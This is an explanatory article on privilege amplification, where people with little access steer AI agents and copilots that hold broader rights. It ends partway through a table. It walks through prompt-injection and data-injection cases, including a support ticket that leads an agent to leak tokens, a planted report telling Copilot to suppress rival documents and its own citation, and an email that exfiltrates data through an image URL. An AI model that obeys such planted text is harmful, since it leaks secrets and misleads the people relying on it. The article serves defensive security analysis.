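# Privilege amplification: when people with low access steer AI systems with high access

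## What privilege amplification is and why AI agents cause it

Privilege amplification occurs when someone uses an AI system to influence an action that they are not allowed to perform themselves. The system is usually an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop, reading inputs, calling tools and acting on the results. Organisations now connect language models to email, databases, code and payment systems, and the same models read text from people who have no access to those systems. Many papers call privilege amplification "privilege escalation", a term that security engineers also use for an attacker gaining new rights on a machine. In amplification, the attacker's own rights do not change, and the action runs with someone else's rights.

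In mid-2025 the security team General Analysis described a case involving Supabase, a database provider, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the scenario, as Willison (2025) recounts it, a customer writes a support ticket telling the agent to read the table of integration tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. A developer then asks the agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent accesses the database through a role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that restrict which rows of a table each user may see. If the model follows the instructions in the ticket, the customer can open it and read the credentials of the developer's company, using only their permission to write to support.

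Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that it knew of no reported customer leak by this route and that its row-level protections remained in force. This is compatible with Willison's account, because the database applied its rules correctly, but those rules exempt the role that was used. Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings telling the model to ignore embedded commands, which it said reduced the risk but did not remove it.

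### Principals, permissions and ambient authority

The customer and the developer are principals, meaning people, organisations or agents that can write information and to whom an organisation can grant or refuse permissions. The ticket is a source, meaning anything an agent reads. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes the same distinction and counts a document or database only through its recorded author. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also applies "principal" to tools and services. The narrower definition fits this subject better because it keeps attention on who wrote the text.

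A permission allows a particular principal to take a particular action, such as a customer writing in a ticket or a developer querying every table. When a request arrives, the access-control system looks up the principal and the action, then allows or refuses the request. This works well as long as whoever sends the request also chose it. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's action can involve four different parties: the actor that chooses the action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request.

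Much of privilege amplification comes from the way programs exercise their rights. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without presenting a specific credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

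Agents commonly work this way too. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software attaches whatever credentials it holds. In the Supabase case, the query for tickets and the query for tokens ran under the same role, and neither included any record of whose instructions had prompted it.

### Hardy's compiler

The problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote statistics on how programmers used the language to a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in the directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The directory also held the billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name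 and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names outside the user's directory, but users had good reason to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to SYSX. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name, but someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The rules for opening a file kept growing until Hardy's last written version needed fourteen boolean operators. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

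In his diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and had no way to keep them apart. That is why a program is called a confused deputy when a party with lower rights leads it into misusing its own higher rights. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody granted the licence, which made it wrong without anyone changing it. Miller and colleagues stress that the compiler was entitled to the access it used, but used it for the wrong purpose.

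Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

Much like the Tymshare user, the customer in the Supabase case gave a program the name of something that the program could access but the customer could not. Hardy's remedy only partly carries over to agents. Miller and colleagues warn that removing ambient authority does not guarantee safety, because the deputy must still keep each authority tied to its intended purpose. A programmer can write that association into a compiler's code, but in an agent the model chooses the tool and arguments each time, and the text it has just read can influence the choice.

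For this reason David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He wrote it for engineers who know SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats a value as a command. A language model has no such division between values and commands, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that designers should limit what a misled model can do, and give up the use case if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

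### The agent loop

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an agent as a language model, a set of tools, and a context. The context starts with the developer's system prompt, which lists the tools, and the user's request. At each step, the agent feeds the whole context to the model, which produces either a tool call or a final answer. If it produces a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the result to the context, and starts the next step.

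Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the same step as a formula:

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

The model f samples the action at step t, given the user's prompt p, the record Tr of all earlier actions and their results, and the memory M that persists between sessions. The paper's example is a cooking assistant asked to find a healthy recipe and order the ingredients. The agent searches for recipes, asks the user to choose one, fetches the ingredient list, checks the pantry and places an order. If the recipe comes from a blog, the blogger's words are part of Tr when the model selects what to buy. In the formula, the next action is conditioned on the blogger's words in the same way as on the user's request.

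Every token in the context can therefore affect the next action. Kim and colleagues add that a given passage's contribution is hard to measure, since that typically requires inspecting the model's internals, which most commercial services do not allow. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace the difficulty to agents joining text from many origins into a single stream, where the model has no reliable indication of who wrote a passage or what authority the writer has.

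Under these conditions, an organisation learns very little from checking the agent's own rights. Suppose an agent tries to delete a file. The access-control system can confirm that the agent may delete it, but the tool call is identical whether the owner asked for a clean-up or a stranger's web page proposed the deletion. Siu and colleagues' central claim is that whether an action is a violation depends on whose instruction led to it and which task it serves, so nobody can judge security from the action alone. The wording of the source isn't enough to judge it either. In an example from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, Ava writes a document and asks an agent to follow it, which may be safe, but following an identically worded document is unsafe if an attacker could have written it.

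### Asking, steering and misleading

A person with low access can exploit an agent in three ways, and they call for different defences.

The simplest way to exploit an agent's access is to ask the agent to do something that it is allowed to do but the user isn't. If the agent doesn't check who is asking, this works without any trick or hidden text. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) describes this fault in Meta's support tool, which acted for whoever asked, and extends the concern to agents that take payments and edit customer records. Those agents could send a refund to the wrong party or override a price, using operations they are authorized to perform.

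Steering is less direct. The attacker writes something that the agent reads while working for somebody else, as the customer did in the Supabase case. Most discussion of steering concerns prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent news. The agent's web search returns a page with a hidden instruction to delete all files on the user's system, and the agent uses its command-line tool to delete them.

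Attackers can also steer an agent without a hidden command. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from what they call data injection, in which the attacker supplies only information and the agent acts on it while trying to help the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it, and the search returns a guide from a fake repository. Like many real installation guides, it gives a command that downloads and runs a script, but this script installs the attacker's software. The guide never tells the agent to abandon its task. By following the guide as the user asked, the agent gives the attacker control of the user's machine. Kim and colleagues compare prompt injection to attacks that insert code into a program, and data injection to attacks that feed a program harmful values without changing its code.

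Injected data can also change what goes into an agent's tools without changing which tools it chooses. If the user asks for a news summary by email, the agent will search for news and then send the email, regardless of what the pages contain. But a phishing link on one of those pages can still end up in the email, which is sent under the user's name.

The boundary between the two kinds of injection is not sharp, and authors draw it differently. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt count any case where data selects a tool, a recipient or a step in the plan as prompt injection, which would include the false installation guide. Under either definition, a filter that looks for suspicious commands will find none in a well-written false guide and will raise false alarms over genuine guides, which consist of commands.

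Misleading targets a person with authority, who acts on the agent's report about text the attacker wrote. David C describes a recruitment system that uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements, and a candidate who adds a hidden line to the CV to tell the model to approve it for interview. The hidden line is a prompt injection, but an attacker can also mislead without one. Xu and colleagues describe attacks on evidence, where fabricated or selectively biased material distorts an agent's conclusions without any explicit instruction.

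Permission checks are weakest in this case because the recruiter is entitled to invite anyone they like, and the agent may have called no tool except the one that opened the file. CVs are meant to influence recruiters, and people have always padded them, but a recruiter who sees only the agent's score can't judge the padding and is relying on an assessment that the candidate wrote.

### The identities an agent can act under

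Every tool call runs under some account, and the choice of account decides whose rights a low-access person can borrow.

| Account behind the tool call | What a user can gain by asking | What a writer can gain by steering |
|---|---|---|
| The asking user's | Nothing beyond the user's own rights | The asking user's rights |
| The builder's | The builder's rights, as far as the agent's tools reach | The same |
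| A shared service account | Whatever the account may do, for any of its tasks | The same |
| The agent's own | Whatever the organisation granted the agent, unless the system also checks the user | The same |

By default, assistants usually act with the access of the user who invokes them. ServiceNow, whose software runs IT and service desks, calls this setting "Dynamic user" in *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* and recommends it unless a specific need justifies another setting. Users can't gain extra access by asking the agent, because it can do no more than they can. Other people can still steer the agent, though, and the exposure grows with the seniority of the user. Agents on a personal computer often get all the access of the user's local account. NIST objects in *Back to the Future* (2026) that such an agent can both impersonate the user and act with very broad access,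 so nobody can show afterwards whether the user or the agent did something.

An agent can also run on the credentials of the employee who built it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making workplace agents, builders can connect a service with their own login. Microsoft warns that end users may then retrieve data or perform actions otherwise available only to the builder. The platform enables this option by default, alongside the option to use the end user's login. Administrators can turn off the builder-login option, but every tool call then needs a signed-in user, and agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail.

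Service accounts avoid that failure. ServiceNow's alternative setting, "AI user", runs the agent under a dedicated account with fixed roles, whoever invokes it. *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* states that ServiceNow's access lists do not govern what an agent may do once it is running, so restricting who can invoke the agent does not remove the danger. The database role in the Supabase case was a similar account, with rights wide enough for any task. NIST adds that where the account amounts to a fixed API key, anyone who obtains the key can use it.

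In the last arrangement, each agent has its own identity. NIST favours this, provided that the organisation ties the identity to the user or system operating the agent. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, gives each agent its own accounts so that its logs distinguish what an agent did alone from what it did for somebody. When an employee asks an agent for something, the agent can do only what both its own permissions and the employee's allow. When an event or a schedule starts the agent, it acts with its own permissions. No user's permissions limit it then, and if the event is a new record or message, whoever wrote it may be the person best placed to steer the agent.

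Giving the agent an account with fewer permissions reduces what an attacker can do through it. But under all four arrangements, the account name on a tool call shows only whose rights the agent used, not who wrote the text it followed.

### What counts as amplification

Privilege amplification occurs when a principal uses an AI system, knowingly or not, to influence an action that the principal is not permitted to perform. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an agent that updates a customer record at Ava's request, using a status from Ben's report. If Ben is not permitted to update customer records, his report has amplified his access, even if it is entirely true and Ava wanted the result. Because the definition does not depend on intent, defenders do not have to guess at motives, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt can state a mechanical rule that an action may proceed only if every principal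 who influenced it was permitted to perform it. Many organisations would be content with the update in this example, and an organisation that wants Ben to have this influence can grant him the permission openly.

Some attacks involve no amplification because the adversary already holds the rights the attack uses. For example, an employee who is allowed to edit the company's public help pages might plant text that leads a colleague's agent to publish a false page. The result is harmful, but the employee could have published the same page by hand, so a defence based on permissions will not block it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt likewise treat collusion between two people who are each authorised for an action as a separate policy question.

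## How to find the paths from low access to high access

An organisation can look for privilege amplification before anybody exploits it, because it depends largely on configuration: who can write where, which agents read there, and what those agents can do. The search has five steps:

1. List the principals and the actions that each may perform directly.
2. List the places where each principal can write, such as a ticket queue, a wiki or somebody's inbox.
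3. List everything that each agent reads and every action it can take.
4. Starting from each principal, follow the links from writing to reading, including those where one agent writes what another reads, until no new actions turn up.
5. Compare the actions each principal can reach with the actions they may perform directly. Any extra ones are amplified.

Network defenders have long drawn similar maps, called attack graphs, to trace how an intruder could move from one machine to the next. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) applies the idea to agents by drawing an arrow from one agent to another when the first can write to a resource that the second can read. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. Parisel's map includes only agents, so anyone looking for privilege amplification also has to add the people who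 write what the agents read.

### Making the lists

The permissions in step 1 mostly come from the access-control system, but they need to stay separate from the other lists. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes who can deliver a message, who can authorise an action and who can request it. In its reimbursement example, a relay can forward a claim that somebody approved a payment, but it isn't allowed to sign the approval or trigger the payment. The permission graph proposed by Siu and colleagues would blur these distinctions, because an edge in it means that one source may "access or influence" another. Amplification is influence without permission, so the map needs one kind of link for permission and another for influence.

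Approvals belong on the list of actions too. Parisel points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. Anyone who can steer the evidence that an approving agent reads can also steer its decision. In Parisel's example, one agent writes evidence to a review queue, and another reads it before deciding on a release that the first agent wants.

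Separating the tools that only read data from the rest helps show which tools matter most. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) does this for the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection in simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Of these, 44 only read the user's own data and 24 write or send something. The last tool fetches web pages, which the paper treats as risky because the requested address can carry data out. The paper reasons that a lookup triggered by an attacker is harmless by itself, because damage requires a later step that changes or transmits data. That holds for automated steps, but not where a person acts on what the agent reports.

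The list of what agents read is the hardest to complete. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 widely used agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and reported 282 exploitable sources, an average of 23.5 per agent. These included memory files, descriptions of add-on skills, file and directory names, and recent commit messages. Vendors typically don't document the sources that agents gather from their surroundings, so an inventory based on product manuals will be incomplete. Li and colleagues analysed the agents' source code, then ran each agent to confirm what reached the model. An organisation without the source code can find some of the sources by logging the text its agents send to the model, where the vendor allows it.

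*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent receives into user queries, tool results, passages retrieved from databases and messages from other agents, which is a useful check on this list. It also describes a smart home where guests can leave messages and the owner can ask an agent to read them out. The same agent can open the front door. Leaving a message and reading one are each harmless, but together they let a guest's words reach an agent that can open the door.

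Inside each agent, the map should link everything the agent reads to everything it can do, because, according to Microsoft, an attacker's prompt injection or a model's mistake can trigger anything the agent can do for a user. Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, adds that an agent may combine its tools in any way at runtime, so an analyst has to consider every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each new tool, but the five steps don't require listing them. Adding a tool never makes an action unreachable, so one pass with every tool switched on gives the worst case.

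### A worked example

For example, an invented company has four kinds of principal and five actions: file a ticket, edit the wiki, merge code, read customer records and make payments. A customer may only file tickets. An intern may also edit the wiki. An engineer may do everything except make payments, and the finance director may do everything except merge code. Of the 20 possible pairs of principal and action, the company permits 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11.

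The company also runs three agents. Its support agent reads tickets, and can read customer records and edit the wiki. Its coding agent reads tickets and the wiki, and can merge code. Its finance assistant reads the wiki and can make payments.

Step 4 is a calculation that repeats until nothing changes. Write P(u) for the actions that principal u may perform directly, and R_k(u) for the actions u can reach after k rounds:

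R_0(u) = P(u)

R_{k+1}(u) = R_k(u) ∪ {actions of every agent that reads something an action in R_k(u) writes}

For the customer, R_0 contains only filing a ticket. The support agent and the coding agent both read tickets, so the first round adds reading records, editing the wiki and merging code. The finance assistant reads the wiki, so the second round adds making payments. A third round adds nothing, because the customer can already reach all five actions. Everyone else may also file tickets, so they can reach all five too. The table shows one route for each pair that the company did not permit.

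| Principal | File ticket | Edit wiki | Merge code | Read records | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Permitted | Support agent | Coding agent | Support agent | Support agent, then finance assistant |
| Intern | Permitted | Permitted | Coding agent | Support agent | Finance assistant |
| Engineer | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Finance assistant |
| Finance director | Permitted | Permitted | Coding agent | Permitted | Permitted |

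All 20 pairs are reachable but only 11 are permitted, so the other 9 are amplified. These involve senior people as well as junior ones. The company kept payments away from engineers and code away from the finance director, but its agents now let engineers reach payments and the finance director reach code. Customers can reach payments only because the support agent can write to the wiki that the finance assistant reads, so a review of each agent on its own would miss that route.

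If the company takes away the support agent's right to edit the wiki, customers can no longer edit the wiki or cause payments, which leaves 7 amplified pairs. If the company instead bars the finance assistant from making payments after it has read the wiki, customers, interns and engineers can no longer cause payments, which leaves 6 pairs. Making both changes leaves 5 pairs.

Some changes that look sensible don't remove any pairs. If the company stops the coding agent from reading tickets, all 9 pairs remain, because a customer's text can still reach the coding agent through the support agent and the wiki. The company therefore has to recalculate the pairs after every change. Parisel likewise repeats the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change.

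Each change also prevents some useful work. Without wiki rights, the support agent can't turn solved tickets into help pages. Under the payment bar, the finance assistant can still pay before it opens the wiki, but it can't follow payment instructions kept there. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe the same trade-off, where an agent can complete one person's task by acting before it reads another person's text.

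Counting reachable actions also measures how much a hijacked agent could do. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) simulated 2,000 cases in which one agent hands part of a task to another, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. With a shared credential, a hijacked helper could reach all 8,100. When a broker narrowed the credential at each hand-off, the helper could reach 1.5 on average. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells this kind of control, and the result follows almost directly from the design, since the narrowed credential covers only the helper's task. The count also includes only actions the helper can take itself, so it understates the helper's reach if the helper can still edit a page that a more powerful agent reads.

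### Links that maps miss

Maps tend to leave out memory because agents write to it in one session and read from it in another. *PerMIT* (2026) notes that observations an agent stores re-enter its context later, so a brief exposure can have a lasting influence, and that shared memory can contaminate other users' sessions even without an attacker. Summarising makes these links harder to trace. According to *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), a model that condenses what it has seen into a short memory can drop the record that the information came from an untrusted source. The map then shows the agent as the author and omits the outsider who supplied the content.

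One user can affect the answers another receives through a shared cache, even if they never write to the same document. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) studies semantic caches, which save money by storing a model's answers and reusing them for similar questions. The cache turns each question into a vector and returns a stored answer if that vector is close enough to the vector of an earlier question. An attacker can ask a question designed to produce a harmful answer, which the cache may then give to somebody who asks something similar. Anyone who can ask a question can therefore write to the cache, even if no permission list gives them write access.

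In code repositories, much of the relevant text doesn't look like a message to anyone. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists README files that any contributor can change, comments in source code, and the output of test programs. File names and commit messages are other examples. Many calendar systems display an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so anyone who knows an employee's email address can write a title and description that the employee's assistant will read.

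Scheduled jobs are easy to overlook because nobody is present when they run. If the finance assistant reads the wiki every night and pays whatever is due, the map should show the same link as it would if the director had asked the assistant to do this.

A person can also influence an agent without writing anything. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt include anyone who controls which messages reach the model, such as the owner of a filter or relay. Someone who can close tickets or reorder a queue may belong on the map for the same reason.

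People who act on an agent's output are the links most likely to undo a fix. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) models a trip planner made of three agents. An instruction slipped into the request sends the research agent to a malicious website, and the final itinerary directs the traveller to a place the attacker chose. The last agent only produces text, which the traveller then acts on. In the invented company, suppose the finance assistant is no longer allowed to make payments after reading the wiki but still writes summaries for the finance director. A false wiki entry can then lead the director to make the payment. Counting that link brings the total back from 6 to 9. The map should include links through people but mark them separately, because a person such as the director may notice the error.

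### Why a reachable path is only a possibility

A map can miss real links, but it can also show paths that don't exist. Parisel describes effective autonomy as a worst case, because successive arrows on a path may depend on different documents, so that no single text passes along the whole path. The example treats the wiki as one place, but if the support agent edits only the help pages and the finance assistant reads only the page of payment rules, customers have no route to payment. Splitting a large source into the parts that agents read and write is often the easiest way to correct a map.

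Even where a path exists, an attack works only if the model follows the instructions planted in what it reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports a public competition with 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models. Participants broke every model at least once, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Newer models vary even more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports a benchmark on which an attacker succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. For most models from other developers, the figure within 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%.

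These rates depend on how hard the attacker tries. Anthropic also reports a test in which an attacking program had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 31 of the scenarios, or 18 with Anthropic's injection detectors switched on. Few real attackers can practise on their target like that, but many can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. On the easier benchmark, attacks succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs. If each email were an independent attempt with that success rate, the chance of at least one success in a thousand would be about 50%.

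Success rates for prompt injection also say little about data injection, such as a wrong account number planted on a wiki page.

Attacks through an agent's memory are also possible but not always likely. Li and colleagues demonstrated attacks on all 12 agents they tested, in some cases by getting the agent to write the attacker's text into its own memory files. But *Bad Memory* (2026), which tested two agent systems with four models, found that untrusted text rarely led an agent to overwrite its trusted files, though text already in those files could influence later sessions. The path through memory belongs on the map, but its likelihood depends on the model and the system around it.

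### Ranking the paths

A map of a real organisation will contain more paths than anyone can close at once. Gandhi and colleagues rank the paths by estimated risk. They multiply each agent's number of connections by the published success rate of attacks on its model, then multiply the results along each path. This ranking is automatic, but the success rates go out of date with each new model, and the number of connections is a poor measure of potential harm because an agent with only one connection may control the bank account.

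Parisel instead scores each link by how far apart the two resources are in the organisation's hierarchy. The score falls by a factor of four for each further level they share, and can double if the resources are sensitive. Links that score below a chosen threshold don't appear on the map. This highlights influence across departments, but it can give a low score to a link between an intern and a finance director in the same department. Parisel also notes that the measure doesn't reflect the severity of an operation.

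Three simpler questions work better for amplification: how many people can write to the start of the path, whether the organisation can undo the action, and how much harm the action could do. The answers for the invented company cover all 9 amplified pairs.

| Path | Who gains the action | Can the company undo it? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki to finance assistant to payment | Customers, interns, engineers | Often not, once the money has left | Stolen funds |
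| Ticket or wiki to coding agent to merge | Customers, interns, finance director | Yes, until the code runs | An attacker's code in the product |
| Ticket to support agent to customer records | Customers, interns | Not if the agent then discloses them | Leaked personal data |
| Ticket to support agent to wiki | Customers | Yes, from the page history | Small in itself |

Payment comes first here because the company may never recover the money. If merged code goes live automatically, merging deserves equal priority, since only one agent stands between a customer and the merge. Reading records would rank higher if the support agent could also reply to tickets, because its replies could show the customer what it had read.

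Wiki editing ranks last on harm, but it is the link that lets customers reach payment, so closing it helps more than its rank suggests. With 10,000 customers, 5 interns and 40 engineers, 10,045 people can reach payment without permission. Removing the support agent's wiki rights cuts that number to 45. The count of amplified pairs falls only from 9 to 7 because it treats all customers as one principal.

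## Workplace copilots: when a junior employee's document shapes an executive's answer

A workplace copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's files, email and chats, which many other people can write. Even a copilot that only writes text can mislead the person who acts on its answer, just as the system that scores CVs can mislead a recruiter.

### From question to answer

Copilots generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds text relevant to a question and passes both to a language model. According to Microsoft's documentation, when an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches an index of the organisation's content, adds the relevant text to the question and sends the result to the model. Copilot then processes the model's answer further before returning it to the employee.

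The index matches meanings as well as keywords, so a search for an email praising a vendor can find one that says a colleague was "amazed". Developers usually cut long files into passages before indexing them. The system in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, uses passages of at most 1,000 characters. It retrieves the 20 that best match the question, reorders them and gives the model a shortlist, such as the top five. A passage makes the shortlist because it resembles the question, whether or not its author was in a position to know the answer.

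Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, write the process as a formula, which needs only one change to include permissions:

a = G(q, R_k(q, K_u))

Here q is the question, K_u is the set of files the asker u may read, R_k picks the k most relevant passages from those files, and the model G writes the answer a. The change is the subscript u, which makes the set of files depend on who asks. Microsoft builds one index of the whole organisation's files in SharePoint, its file-sharing service, but states that Copilot shows users only data they have permission to view.

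### What the permission filter leaves open

The permission filter keeps a salary file out of an intern's answers, but it doesn't keep a false sales report out of a director's, because the report's author wants the director to read it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classes permission checks on retrieval as a defence of confidentiality and planting false documents as mainly an attack on integrity.

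The integrity problem grows with seniority. If W(d) is the set of people who can write to file d, the people who can put text into u's answers are:

Writers(u) = ⋃ W(d), taken over every file d in K_u

Giving u access to another file can enlarge this set but never shrink it. Suppose an intern can read 300 files, which 20 people can edit, and a director can read 60,000 files, which 1,500 people can edit. Then 75 times as many people can influence the director's answers as can influence the intern's, and the company bases much larger decisions on the director's answers.

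People can also add themselves to the set by emailing the director, because Copilot searches the director's mailbox and Microsoft indexes new mail in near real time. An employee can also save a file on a site the director can access. If the employee instead sends a link that works for the whole organisation, Microsoft adds the file to the director's index only after the director opens the link.

Retrieval software doesn't make up for this. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that a retrieval library such as FAISS doesn't track who owns a document or who may write to it, and treats anyone who can edit a shared wiki as a possible attacker. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), Shim, Karim and colleagues label private data to control who may receive it. Such labels protect the data's secrecy but not its accuracy.

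### ConfusedPilot and the two sales reports

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) carried out the first detailed study of this problem in a commercial product. They tested Microsoft 365 Copilot using a fictional clothing company with three employees. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a quarterly report on fleece jackets. The report shows rising revenue in three districts, at $11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million, and includes plans for an expansion. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about jacket sales before deciding what to do in the region. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, has no part in that decision but wants the company to leave the region.

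Eve writes a rival report that lists revenue of $1.1 million, $4.1 million and $5.3 million, all falling, and includes a plan to shut down sales there. She shares it with Alice and Bob. The attack fails because when Bob asks about jacket sales, Copilot presents both reports with their authors' names and links to the files. RoyChowdhury and colleagues reason that Bob would become suspicious and somebody would then question Eve's report.

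Eve then adds a sentence to her report telling Copilot to prefer that report over every other document. Copilot now gives Bob only Eve's version and never mentions Alice's report. Eve has no access to Bob's conversation and does not touch Alice's file. The sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of Eve's file.

The answer still named Eve, so Bob could have checked who wrote the figures. When Eve added a sentence to her report asking Copilot not to cite it, the answer no longer included her name or the link. Bob might then assume the figures came from Copilot's own knowledge. If he instead rejects every answer without a citation, Eve has still made Copilot less useful to him. In another variant, Eve marked her report as confidential, and Copilot refused to answer, even though Bob had access to Alice's report.

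Copilot's answers kept using a planted report for a short time after the report was deleted, because Copilot was searching a stored copy. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that this lasted about 42 seconds, or 74 seconds if the attacker removed the text but kept the file. During that time, the answer linked to a page that no longer existed. For genuine documents the delays were 164 and 183 seconds, so a confidential file shared by mistake could still appear in answers after its removal.

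Those windows are short, but copying can extend the influence indefinitely. If Bob pastes the answer into a planning document, Copilot can retrieve that document for the next person who asks. Even if Eve deletes her report, the false figures will remain in a file written by the sales director.

The study is stronger evidence that these attacks were possible than that they were reliable. It measures how long each attack took to change Copilot's answers, from just over a minute to about ten minutes in most tests, but not how often the attack worked. The sample answers also contain unexplained errors. In the failed attack, the figures Copilot attributes to Eve combine Alice's revenues with Eve's percentage falls, and the links point to the wrong reports.

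Without any tool call, the copilot let Eve hide both her own name and Alice's competing report from Bob, and so influence a decision that the company had reserved for him. If she had emailed him the false report herself, he would have known that it came from a saleswoman and could have compared it with Alice's.

### An email from outside the company

Eve at least worked for the company. In 2025 the security team Aim Labs showed that an outsider could reach an employee's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how it worked:

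1. The attacker sends an employee a long email that covers many common workplace topics, so that some part of it will match a later question.
2. The employee asks Copilot about one of those topics, and the search places the email in the prompt alongside internal material.
3. Text in the email directs the model to put the most sensitive information it can see into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker.

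The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft had defences at several of these steps, but the attack got past them all. Its classifier for prompt injection missed the email because the text appeared to address the human recipient. Its filter for outside links missed links written in an alternative format, and its restrictions on image sources allowed a Microsoft service that would fetch the attacker's address. The email also said not to refer to it, so Copilot did not list it as a source.

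Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The permission filter worked correctly, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the internal files. But the filter only controls what reaches the person asking, and the answer carried the data on to someone with no access. Read permissions therefore protect secrets only if the answer cannot carry them outside the organisation.

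Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia writes that administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed it had affected no customers. SecurityWeek reported in December 2025 that a shared document, calendar invitation or email could steer Google's Gemini Enterprise in much the same way when an employee later ran a search. Google has since changed the product. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes further flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, including one that used its memory, which Microsoft has also patched.

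Vendors can stop this kind of theft by blocking the routes data can take out of their products. Microsoft (2025) explains that it blocks known routes with fixed rules, which hold even when an injection succeeds. For the remaining risks, it relies on the user's explicit consent before an action. Neither measure would help Bob, because no data leaves the company when he reads a false sales figure, and any consent would come from Bob himself, whom Eve has misled.

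Microsoft also says that influence over a model's output counts as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data theft or unintended actions. A bad decision based on a steered answer does not clearly qualify. Yet in a later post on what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, Microsoft describes such a decision as a serious harm. In its hypothetical example, a chief financial officer clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's blog. The button carries a hidden instruction that the assistant stores in its memory, and weeks later the assistant recommends that company for a contract worth millions. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 real attempts of this kind from 31 companies, all ordinary businesses promoting themselves, and found that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

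Engineers face the same risk with technical advice. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) studies an assistant that recommends repairs for failing servers. The assistant uses instructions from sources such as a wiki that many people edit, and it leaves an engineer to run the commands.

### False documents that contain no commands

Eve's plain false report failed in 2024, but later tests show that data injection can work on its own. Zhurekbay and colleagues added one passage of at most 100 words to a large collection of documents, then asked eight models questions they had previously answered correctly. They compared several ways of writing the passage, using 100 questions from each of three public question sets. The table gives the range across the three sets for two OpenAI models.

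| How the passage presents the wrong answer | GPT-5.2 gave it | GPT-5.5 gave it |
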